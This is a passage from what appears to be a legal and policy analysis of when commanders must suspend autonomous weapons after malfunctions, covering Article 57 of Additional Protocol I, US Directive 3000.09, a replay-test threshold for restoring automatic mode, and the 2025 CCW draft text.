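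The crew's presence makes the problem much smaller, because the operator can stop the launchers by hand when no one can reach headquarters. An autonomous drone searching for targets far from its unit has no one nearby who can do this. When its permission expires, it has to fly home, land or destroy itself, and any people it was protecting lose that protection.

### Returning to automatic mode

A town under attack cannot wait for a full investigation like the one into the Tornado's loss, so the order calls for a test result instead where possible. In the replay test, technicians run the software on 100 targets recorded in the conditions in which the errors occurred, and it passes if it mislabels no more than four. Software that is back at a 2% error rate passes about 95% of the time, while software still at 10% passes about 2% of the time.

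Requiring a perfect score would be a mistake. Even software that is working normally has only about a 13% chance of getting all 100 right, so the battery could stay in manual mode for months even though nothing is wrong.

The test requires enough recordings from the conditions in which the errors occurred. If the errors occurred in freezing fog and the technicians have only 12 recordings from such conditions, they cannot run it. Headquarters could then restore automatic mode for clear weather and keep manual mode for fog. A replay also doesn't check the camera or radar, so technicians have to inspect those separately.

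Headquarters decides when to restore automatic mode because the battery commander, who can see the town she is protecting, will be under pressure to restore it early. Blycha and colleagues suggest requiring separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer for certain kinds of attack. A similar rule could require both an operational officer and an engineer to approve the return to automatic mode.

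For the first 50 engagements afterwards, headquarters could lower the limit from four errors to two. This would stop healthy software about 26% of the time, which would be far too often in normal use. But software that has just failed is more likely to fail again, and the lower limit would catch a 10% error rate 97% of the time.

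## The treaty duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The existing rule closest to a duty to suspend an autonomous weapon is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty mainly about wars between states. Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians. Under paragraph 2(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as hospitals do), or that the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

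The duty to cancel or suspend an attack does not depend on whether the weapon is working properly. Even a bad malfunction would not trigger it as long as the weapon's targets were lawful and the expected civilian harm was not excessive. If a crowded bus stopped beside a lone army truck that a drone was about to hit, the duty would apply even if the drone was working perfectly.

### What the words require

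Paragraph 2(a), on planning, binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but paragraph 2(b) does not specify whom it binds. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concludes that 2(b) applies at every level, from the planners to the crew. In one of his examples, a tank driver ordered to destroy a bridge sees that fleeing civilians have taken shelter under it. The driver must at least hold fire until they can leave, or ask a superior to confirm the order in light of the new facts.

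Some commentators object that a driver or pilot in a large operation cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the advantage depends on the operation as a whole. Destroying one bridge, for example, may achieve little unless the army destroys all of them. The operator of an autonomous weapon would often face the same difficulty. But the difficulty hardly matters when the target is civilian, because an operator can recognise a school bus without knowing the wider plan.

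The treaty also does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent. If a drone's camera records a school bus and nobody is watching the feed, a commander could argue that nothing became apparent to anyone. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, answers this well by stating that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. A commander therefore can't escape the duty by choosing not to look.

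Jensen (2020), an American law professor, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law requires an attack to comply with the rules but does not require human judgement in targeting. He would let the weapon call off an attack on evidence from its own sensors. The ICRC insists that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, but on either view, a program that holds fire when it detects a bus would help people comply.

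"Apparent" suggests something stronger than a suspicion, though armed forces have sometimes suspended attacks on suspicion alone. On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, planners began to doubt that the convoys they were attacking were military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large groups. According to Quéguiner, NATO suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to check. The check revealed both military and civilian vehicles, and NATO called off all attacks. He thinks the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but could still be liable for not having doubted the targets before the first strikes. The episode shows that suspending an attack on mere doubt is practicable. It is weaker evidence that the law requires this, since NATO may simply have been prudent.

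It takes less evidence to forbid starting an attack than to require stopping one. Before an attack starts, Quéguiner writes, an attacker in doubt must get more information and may not lawfully bomb on a mere suspicion that the target is military. The Protocol also presumes that objects normally used for civilian purposes are civilian if there is doubt.

This makes it important to know when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Suppose a drone searches an area for three hours and strikes several targets. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the drone, so the duty to suspend covers the whole search. The United States suggested in a 2019 working paper that activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac,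 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites that paper. The American view does not necessarily protect civilians less, because if the attack has not begun while the drone is searching, doubt alone still requires the operator to make further checks.

The treaty does not define "cancelled" or "suspended". In ordinary usage, cancelling an attack ends it, while suspending it means it may resume. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, whereas resuming a suspended attack may not need one. They add that an operator who gives the weapon new instructions during a pause, such as a different target description, may be starting a new attack.

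Forces can sometimes stop an attack even after launching a weapon. In another case from 1999 that Quéguiner recounts, a NATO pilot attacking a radar noticed a church nearby after releasing his weapon, and steered it into some woods. Paragraph 2(b) contains no conditions for resuming an attack and no rule about whether other units must stop, so a standing suspension procedure has to supply both.

### Constant care and feasible precautions

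Paragraph 1 of Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner argues that this requirement has legal force of its own, although many readers take it as a general aim. Paragraph 2 covers only attacks, but the "military operations" in paragraph 1 include troop movements and other activity before combat. The duty of care would therefore apply to an armed drone on its way to the front.

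Jensen quotes the scholars Jenks and Liivoja, who conclude that an autonomous aircraft should be able to lose its link without crashing into civilian buildings. He also cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations. Its experts agreed that constant care requires people to stay aware of the situation throughout an operation, not only while preparing it.

The duty of constant care is thus a better basis than paragraph 2(b) for acting on an anomaly that has not yet led to an attack. But it is so general that a commander can meet it by grounding her drones, and arguably also by keeping them flying and assigning a second person to watch the screen.

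Paragraph 2(a) requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that targets are military, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to minimise incidental civilian harm. They must also refrain from attacks they expect to cause excessive harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists factors that may affect what is feasible, including the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, the safety of the attacker's own troops, and whether there are alternatives.

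The ICRC position paper applies these duties to the choice of an autonomous weapon. Attackers may have to choose a weapon that people can stop over one that they cannot, and sometimes a non-autonomous weapon over an autonomous one. Using an autonomous weapon does not excuse commanders from taking precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. They therefore have a poor defence if they use a drone that engages targets too fast for anyone to intervene when a slower weapon would have worked. But a slower weapon might not be a real alternative against a salvo of incoming missiles.

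### Countries outside the Protocol

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding, still applies to them. The ICRC's study of customary law includes a duty to cancel or suspend attacks, and Jensen also regards paragraph 2 as a statement of existing custom. In remarks at a Sanremo roundtable, published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker giving a personal view and not that of the Israel Defense Forces said it was widely accepted that custom requires some precautions, but that there were disagreements about the scope and wording of the rule.

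Under the treaty, an attack "shall be" cancelled or suspended. The ICRC's summary of the duty, which cites both custom and the treaty, requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend it. Read literally, the treaty is stricter, though it can hardly require anyone to stop a shell already in flight. The difference in wording could matter in a close case.

American officials have accepted the duty to take precautions while rejecting a general requirement of human control. In a 2019 speech quoted by Jensen, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, referred to "the obligation to take feasible precautions" to protect civilians, but he saw "nothing intrinsically valuable" in operating a weapon manually when an autonomous function could do it. American investigators of the Kunduz strike also criticised the gunship's crew for failing to take feasible precautions. Ney's speech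 does not settle whether a commander needs a suspension procedure.

### Three anomalies

Suppose a unit uses drones that search for enemy tanks, and an operator watches the video and can call off any attack. One drone selects a civilian delivery van. If the operator recognises the van before the drone fires, paragraph 2(b) clearly requires him to stop the attack.

The paragraph does not clearly require the operator to ground the drone afterwards. However, the unit must verify the next target, and the operator now knows that the software can mistake a van for a tank. The unit has a good case for continuing if he can identify each target on the video himself, but a further attack would be hard to defend if fog leaves him with only the software's label.

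In a second case, the drone selects only real tanks, but it flies past three in the open to attack a fourth behind a barn, and the engineers cannot work out why. Paragraph 2(b) does not require the attack to be cancelled or suspended, because every target is military and no excessive civilian harm is expected.

The ICRC could still reach that result through the separate ban on indiscriminate attacks. It argues that a commander violates the ban by using a weapon whose effects she cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and compares this to "blind firing". It is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, which it considers likely to be indiscriminate by nature. Jensen's approach supports the opposite conclusion, because he judges a weapon by whether its attacks comply with the law.

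A good record is some evidence that the weapon chooses targets correctly. But a weapon that chooses wrongly 5% of the time still has about a 21% chance of making 30 correct choices in a row. The record is also weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in new conditions. If the software is in fact responding to tracks in the mud, it could start selecting tractors when the unit moves to farmland. The case for stopping is therefore much stronger when the surroundings are about to change or civilians are nearby than when the drone is over an empty desert it has searched many times.

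In the third anomaly, a unit 200 kilometres away reports that an identical drone has hit a farmhouse. That report does not make anything apparent about the target that the first unit's drone is approaching, so paragraph 2(b) does not by itself require the first unit to stop its attack.

The report does affect the next launch. According to the ICRC, people who activate an autonomous weapon must consider the risk of error and malfunction, along with all reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances. Once the commander has read the report, a similar error is foreseeable. If the other drone had a cracked lens, she can inspect her own lenses and carry on. If nobody knows the cause and both units run the same software, she should at least ask by radio what conditions the other drone was flying in, which is nearly always feasible.

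An anomaly can be serious without making it apparent that any particular target is civilian. Suppose the trucks are civilian in the example of the drones that mislabelled 2 of every 100 trucks as tanks in testing and 30 of every 100 in snow. If 50 tanks and 100 trucks pass in clear weather, and the software recognises every tank, it labels 52 vehicles as tanks, of which 2 (about 4%) are civilian trucks. In snow, it labels 80 vehicles as tanks, of which 30 (37.5%) are civilian trucks.

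An operator who could see only the label would still believe that each target was probably a tank, so someone could argue that the threshold in paragraph 2(b) was never met, even though the unit would destroy 30 civilian trucks. The duty to verify deals with this case better. If the unit had any better way to check its targets but relied on a label it knew to be wrong more than a third of the time, it would not have done everything feasible to verify them.

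### Whether a duty to stop implies a duty to prepare

A person can comply with a duty to suspend an attack only if they can notice a problem and stop the weapon. With an autonomous weapon, both abilities depend largely on decisions made before launch. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a drone will send back pictures and accept an order to abort. The operator has to know what to look for and whether they need permission to give that order. The argument for a duty to prepare is that whoever launches the weapon must arrange these things first.

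The ICRC holds that autonomous weapons must be designed so that the user can monitor the circumstances and deactivate the weapon in time to suspend an attack when the law requires it. It says a weapon that does not allow this needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it.

Boulanin and colleagues report that some governments also read Article 57 as indirectly requiring supervision. They cite a paper that Venezuela submitted for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Jensen, who rejects any general requirement of human judgement, still writes that all autonomous weapons "must have the capacity to cancel or suspend an attack". His agreement on this point is good evidence that support for the capacity to stop extends beyond campaigners.

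However, the argument needs a further premise, that attackers may not put themselves in a position where they cannot comply. Being unable to do something usually excuses a person from doing it, and does not by itself oblige them to become able. If enemy fire destroys a soldier's radio, he is not at fault for missing an order to cease fire. Paragraph 2(a) supports the further premise because it requires attackers to choose weapons and tactics with civilian safety in mind. A commander who launches a drone with its abort function switched off, for no military reason, has not done so.

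This establishes at most a duty to have some means of stopping. A duty to tell people when and how to use it needs separate support. The 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Jensen quotes, provides some. During the negotiations, Switzerland and other countries worried that Article 57 could burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. According to the commentary, the high command has a "duty to instruct personnel adequately" so that even those of low rank can act correctly. An operator who has to guess how many false labels are too many has not been adequately instructed. However, the commentary is an interpretation and not part of the treaty. A commander could also instruct her operators through training and drills instead of a written procedure. Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, on commanders' duties to prevent breaches, may offer further support.

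A written procedure would not be enough on its own. The ICRC notes that the duty to suspend continues during an attack, so instructions issued beforehand cannot replace attention while the attack is under way.

One reply is that the law requires only what is feasible. Jamming can make a constant video link impossible, and a supervisor may add little when a weapon has to react in seconds. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some governments believe that automated air-defence systems can sometimes take precautions better than people can. Quéguiner explains that the law does not oblige a country to buy the most precise weapons, although a country that already owns them must use them where practicable. By analogy, a poor army need not buy satellite links, but it should use the radios it has.

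This is a strong reply to a demand for expensive equipment, but a much weaker one to a demand for a procedure, which a commander and an engineer could draft in a few days. Feasibility would still affect what they wrote, because stopping a weapon that is defending people can itself lead to deaths.

Another reply is that armies lawfully use many weapons that nobody can recall, such as ordinary artillery and "fire and forget" missiles. Paragraph 2(b) would forbid these if it required every weapon to be recallable. Jensen quotes the analysts Horowitz and Scharre, who observe that people have been unable to abort an attack after launch since they first threw rocks at each other. Jensen treats the duty to suspend as continuing until launch.

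The comparison is fair for a missile that flies straight to a target someone has just checked, but less so for a weapon that searches for a long time. The longer a weapon searches, the harder it is to justify having no way to stop it, because civilians are more likely to enter the target area in the meantime. Israel's Harpy NG, which attacks radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters a target area at random, once every three hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 1% during a two-minute missile flight and about 95% during a nine-hour search.

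Limits set before launch may also reduce the need to cancel or suspend an attack. Boulanin and colleagues describe a common view among governments that people can make the legal assessment further in advance when the environment is predictable and contains no civilians. A commander who sends a weapon to search an area of open sea for an hour, looking only for one class of warship, may have little need to recall it. The ICRC partly accepts this, since it allows self-destruction where supervision is not feasible, but it denies that such technical features alone fulfil the duty to take precautions.

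Limits on targets work only if the software recognises those targets correctly, and an anomaly puts that in doubt. A time limit is more robust because it caps the harm from one flight whatever the cause, but it would not stop the unit from relaunching the same faulty drone an hour later. To prevent that, someone has to notice the problem and know that it is a reason to stop.

Article 57 gives good support to a duty to have a workable way to stop an attack, at least where civilians may be present and the weapon searches long enough for the situation to change. It gives weaker support to a duty to put the arrangements in writing. A commander with one drone and a trained operator who knows the warning signs and can stop it has probably done enough. The same arrangement is less likely to be enough when several units share the same software, because an operator who sees one drone's output cannot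 know what the other units have reported unless someone has arranged to tell him.

This reading remains contested, and the ICRC acknowledges that governments disagree about which limits follow from existing law. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a treaty that would go beyond existing law where necessary. The ICRC also wants a treaty to clarify duties that it believes states already have, so opponents cannot infer from this call alone that no clear duty exists yet.

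### Reviewing a weapon after approval

Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewers look at how the weapon works in its normal or expected use. Under Article 82, the military's legal advisers give advice on particular operations, and they could also check a unit's suspension procedure.

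According to the ICRC, a state that has approved a weapon must review it again if a modification changes its function or effects. This includes changes that machine learning makes to how the weapon selects or engages targets. Jensen likewise expects follow-up reviews of weapons that change or learn on the battlefield, and wants reviewers to test whether a weapon can call off an attack. A software update that fixes a fault could therefore require a new review before units use it, if it changes how the weapon selects targets.

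It is less clear what Article 36 requires when a weapon misbehaves without having changed. The drone software in the snow is identical to the version that the reviewers approved, but they based their approval on a prediction of how it would perform in expected conditions. If those conditions included snow, the prediction was wrong, and a state that takes Article 36 seriously would reopen the review. If they did not, the unit is using the drones in conditions that the reviewers did not consider, and such a state would either restrict the drones to clear weather or review them for snow. However, the article refers to a "new" weapon, so a state could argue that it need not do any of this.

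A review is most useful for the third anomaly, the misfire in another unit, because reviewers can collect reports from every unit and recommend limits for all of them, while the commander who reads the report sees only her own drones. But Boulanin and colleagues point out that these reviews are national procedures with no international oversight or agreed standards, so two countries could examine the same fault and reach different conclusions.

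Reviews also take time, and Article 36 does not expressly require a state to stop using a weapon during a repeat review. Under the US Army's ammunition rules, by contrast, suspension comes first.

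## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, covers failures in autonomous weapons in much more detail than Article 57 does. It requires designers to build weapons that people can stop, and officials to check this before units receive them. It gives much less guidance on when a commander in the field must stop one.

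### Which version is in force

In June 2026, President Trump's memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also requires a review every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for tighter definitions. There seems to have been no public report of a new version since then, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

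The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy, so an update could keep the technical requirements and cut the reviews. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include dealing with malfunctions, but none of its published orders uses the term, though a classified annex may.

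One of its orders requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Waymo could stop its taxis from using freeways, but a weapons supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would have to persuade the government to act. The rule protects troops from losing a weapon mid-battle because of a company's decision, but it also makes it more important that an official is responsible for receiving the supplier's warning.

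Congress does not appear to have made the directive as a whole into law. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* adds a section to the US Code that requires notification when the department waives its rules on autonomy, but the rules themselves remain policy. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The bill had not become law by early December.

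### What the weapon must be able to do

When the department reissued the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the policy, called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. That is fair overall, but several smaller changes affect suspension.

The 2012 version called for weapons that end an engagement or ask the operator for input if they cannot finish it within the intended time. The 2023 version adds the intended area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". This could help with the drones that mistook trucks for tanks in snow. Under the 2023 version, if the commander had limited them to clear weather, they should have ended the engagement or asked the operator for input once it snowed. This would work only if the drones could detect snow and the commander had thought of the limit beforehand.

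The 2012 directive also required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer wording better reflects what tests can prove, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

In a third change, the US Department of Defense dropped a rule on lost communications in 2023. The 2012 rule covered semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned vehicle and lost its link, its design had to prevent it from choosing new targets by itself, unless senior officials approved an exception. The practical difference is probably small, because a weapon designed to start choosing targets when it loses its link counts as having an autonomous mode and so generally still needs senior approval. Under either version, the officials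 could approve a weapon that keeps operating without contact.

Both versions require clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate functions, and feedback on the system's status. The 2023 version adds that the display should make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Better feedback would have helped on the Gettysburg, where the sailors on watch did not know that their identification equipment had failed. It would have helped the drone operator in the snow less, because every component was working and a status display could have shown no fault. An operator can learn from a deactivation procedure how to turn off a function, but not how many errors make it necessary to do so.

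### Testing after a change

After a weapon passes its first operational tests, the department keeps collecting data on it and tests later changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides much of what this involves. Testers also look for new "operating states" (roughly, the conditions or modes a system can be in) and for changes in how the system moves between them.

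In the air-defence battery described earlier, automatic and manual mode would be two such states, and only a person could restore automatic mode. An update that let the software restore it by itself would leave both modes unchanged but add a new way of moving between them. Under the directive, such a change "may require" new operational tests of the whole system.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The directive contains general requirements, including tests that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it using new data, but it sets no pass mark and leaves detailed guidance to other offices.

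Since 2023, the officials who approve a weapon for use must also verify that there is monitoring to identify changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. They must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". Both requirements would help with the drones in the snow, but they don't cover whether units should keep flying while the engineers work on the correction, which could take days or weeks.

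### The governable principle

The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons. The fifth, "governable", commits the department to designing AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences and to having "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

"Unintended behavior" is close to the idea of an anomaly, and the principle can apply even if nobody is hurt. A drone that flies past three tanks to attack a fourth for no reason anyone can find would arguably qualify, although Article 57 would not require its operator to call off the attack. The principle requires the ability to deactivate the drone but does not require anyone to use that ability.

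One could argue that the ability to stop a drone is of little use if operators do not know when to use it. The directive also tells commanders to employ AI consistently with the principles, so a commander who launched a drone with its abort function disabled for no good reason would struggle to justify that decision. It is harder to argue that the directive requires a written list of triggers, because a commander whose operators can stop their drones at any time has preserved the ability that the principle describes.

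The department has also had few people to put its principles into practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office chosen in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). This shortage makes it less likely that anyone checks whether units have a workable way to stop a drone in combat.

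### Who has to do what

The directive gives different duties to different people:

| Who | Duties that bear on suspension | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Designers, working for the military services | Build weapons that end an engagement or ask the operator when they cannot keep to their limits; provide status feedback and a way to deactivate functions | Which anomalies should lead someone to deactivate them |
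| Testers | Set standards for collecting data after fielding; test changes | Whether units stop using the weapon in the meantime |
| Senior officials who approve weapons | Verify that monitoring, training and deactivation procedures exist | Who withdraws the weapon if it later misbehaves |
| Military services | Write doctrine, tactics and training; certify operators; provide for monitoring | Whether the tactics must include triggers |
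| Combatant commanders | Use weapons consistently with their design, testing, training, doctrine and approval | Whether to set local triggers |
| Anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon | Act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement | What appropriate care means after an anomaly |

Combatant commanders are the senior officers who run American operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or a field, such as special operations. A battery or drone-unit commander is several levels below them. The directive applies to her mainly through the duty of appropriate care and the orders and manuals her superiors issue under it.

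The directive does not explicitly require a field commander to set suspension triggers or to stop using a weapon throughout the unit after an anomaly. Three of its provisions could still lead to that result.

The duty to use a weapon consistently with its testing comes closest to requiring suspension. If testers tried the drones only in clear weather and the approval reflected this, flying them in snow would be inconsistent with the approval, and the whole unit would have to stop when the snow began. But this duty depends on the conditions, not on how the drones behave. If the tests had included some snow, the commander could keep flying the drones while their error rate rose to 30% and still argue that she was using them as approved.

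The services could also put triggers in their own documents. The directive requires them to write tactics and procedures for each weapon, and requires combatant commanders to use the weapon consistently with them. It also requires everyone who operates a weapon to follow "weapon system safety rules", which it defines as guidance from a competent authority on safety problems that present a significant risk of a mishap. Under the current directive, the Army could issue a safety rule grounding the drones after six false labels in 100, and every commander using them would have to obey it.

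The remaining requirement is appropriate care, which the directive does not define. A commander who has read a report that 30 of 100 trucks were falsely labeled and sends the drones out again unchanged has probably not shown appropriate care. But she could switch to manual approval, fly only over areas without civilian traffic, or assign a second operator. Any of these would be a reasonable defense if she were accused of having no written procedure.

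### Whether a breach can be punished

Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, punishes disobedience and dereliction of duty. A service member can break it by violating a lawful general regulation, even without knowing the regulation exists. But the Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for military trials, says that provisions giving only general guidelines may not be enforceable in this way. Most of the directive assigns tasks to offices, and its phrase "appropriate care" is so general that a prosecutor would probably not rely on it as an order.

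Dereliction is the more likely charge. The prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. The duty can come from a regulation, an order, a standard operating procedure or the custom of the service. Neglect means showing less care than a reasonably prudent person would have in the same circumstances. Neglect that results in someone's death can bring up to 18 months' confinement.

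This standard is much easier to meet than the ones in the dispute about war crimes, because a prosecutor does not have to show that the commander meant to hit civilians or knew that she was taking a serious risk. It can also cover a failure to prepare. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, its captain pleaded guilty to dereliction. So did a chief petty officer who had not adequately trained sailors to use the ship's steering system. The collision did not involve an autonomous weapon, but the chief petty officer's case is a useful analogy for a commander whose operators do not know when to stop one.

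Suppose the Army's manual for the drones has a rule that commanders must ground them after six false labels in 100. A commander who reads it, sees 30 in 100 and keeps flying has ignored a specific duty, and the case against her is strong. If the manual has no such rule, the prosecutor must show that she had a duty to make one herself. Her lawyer would point out that the department wrote a long directive about failures in autonomous weapons but never asked field commanders for a suspension procedure. It is hard to say that every prudent commander should have thought of one when the department's experts did not.

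The directive could still be useful evidence against a commander who had no procedure. Its definition of failure includes unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so she could hardly claim that nobody had warned her that such weapons can behave abnormally. Its requirements for training and status feedback also show what the department thinks an operator needs. If most drone units came to have written triggers for suspending their weapons, the prosecutor could cite that custom as the source of a duty to have a procedure. A commander without one is therefore much safer from prosecution before the custom develops than she would be afterward.

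Even a good case may not go to trial, because commanders and military lawyers decide whether to bring charges. The Kunduz investigators found that several people had held unreasonable beliefs, which is close to what neglect requires, but the military handled every case administratively. The directive does not bind anyone outside the American military. A foreign or international court could treat it as evidence of what a well-equipped army considers practicable, but following it would not excuse an attack that broke the law of war.

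### Waivers and gaps

Human Rights Watch (2023) called for the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons to be transparent and for limits on waivers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and any one of four senior officials can request a waiver. A waiver removes the check that monitoring and deactivation procedures are in place before units receive the weapon. The separate duties to build a usable interface, test the weapon and use it with appropriate care still apply. But an urgently needed weapon is also likely to have been tested in a hurry, so the check is most useful when a waiver is most likely.

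The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version omits that exception, but the change may matter much less in practice than it seems to, because another paragraph, outside the part that can be waived, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews, as do other Pentagon directives. The secrecy of the process is harder to defend. If the public never learns of a waiver, nobody outside the department can ask whether the review was waived for a weapon that killed the wrong people.

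Operator-supervised weapons, such as the Patriot, that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects are exempt from senior review and so need no waiver. The services must still provide for monitoring of these weapons, but the three senior officials do not verify that they have done so. The exemption makes sense for a crewed battery with a long record, but less sense once the army replaces the battery's recognition software with a new AI model, because the record was built with the old software.

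Human Rights Watch also notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has taken an active part in US drone strikes. A further gap is that the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and it is debatable whether a program that only finds targets and passes them to a launcher counts as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover a faulty analysis program that serves several launchers.

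### Whether the existing rules are enough

Commanders can already stop using a weapon under their authority over their units, the law of war requires them to take precautions, and military law punishes neglect. The directive covers everything from ship defences to small drones, so no single threshold for suspension would suit them all. Suspending a weapon after six errors could be sensible for a drone over farmland but disastrous for a ship's defences during a missile attack. People who know each weapon can better write the details, which is how the Army already handles ammunition. On this view, a new department-wide rule would add paperwork and might make officers slower to use weapons that protect people.

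This is a good argument against a single threshold but a weaker one against requiring a procedure. The officers responsible for the Gettysburg had authority to stop it, general duties of care and weeks of warning about its identification equipment, yet the published findings mention no restriction on its fire. General duties also leave the decision to the operator, who is under the most pressure and has a few seconds to judge whether an odd result is bad enough to justify leaving a town or convoy less protected.

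Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, puts more emphasis on naming who is responsible. It covers all of the ministry's AI, not only weapons, throughout a system's life, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. A worried unit could call the named officer, which would help when a fault affects many units at once. But JSP 936 is a policy for organisations and projects, so a British battery commander would also have to rely on lower-level orders to know how many errors should end automatic mode.

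The US directive could fill most of this gap with one sentence requiring the services to include thresholds for suspending each weapon in the tactics they already have to write for it. The services would set the thresholds, and a field commander could tighten them for her own conditions. This would give her a rule to follow, and a prosecutor could point to a much clearer duty if she ignored it.

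## The UN text on autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

The US directive applies only to the American military. Governments have also been discussing common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on a draft, and the group's chair, Dutch Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised it after each round of talks.

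### Three clauses in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the group's draft of 18 December 2025. (The initials stand for the expert group and for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) Three of its clauses are relevant to suspension:

| Subject | Verb | What states would do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivation | "should" | Ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves | When anyone has to deactivate a weapon |
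| Guidance | "should" | Give personnel guidance and instructions on using the weapons, such as policies, doctrine and procedures | Whether the guidance covers anomalies |
| Incidents | "must" | Have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of the law of war | Whether units stop using the weapon in the meantime |

The words "and/or" weaken the deactivation clause. A drone that destroys itself after three hours would satisfy the clause even if nobody could recall it before then. In the snow, such a drone could keep mistaking trucks for tanks until the three hours were up. The ICRC position paper is stricter, since it accepts self-destruction only for weapons that their users cannot deactivate. The draft also doesn't define "timely", which could mean before the next shot or before the end of the flight.

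The guidance clause comes closest to calling for a standing suspension procedure. One of its stated purposes is to reduce the risk of unintended engagements, and the same paragraph calls for training and understandable controls. But a manual that explained only how to launch the weapon, and not how to suspend it, would still count as guidance.

The clause on incidents has the strongest verb but covers few anomalies. It would have required an investigation of the Kunduz strike. It probably would not have required one for the loss of the Tornado, because mistaken fire on an ally does not normally violate the law of war. It also would not require one for 30 false labels on a drone whose weapons are locked. The US Army's ammunition rules, by contrast, require soldiers to report a malfunction even if it hurt nobody.

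Under another sentence in the draft, states "must" take all the measures into account when they design, develop and use these weapons. A government would therefore have to consider deactivation but could apparently decide against it.

### Whether the measures would be compulsory

By July 2026, the draft listed deactivation as one of four ways to keep weapons under human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group's final session, lists the other three as a responsible chain of command, limits on things such as area and duration, and an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters.

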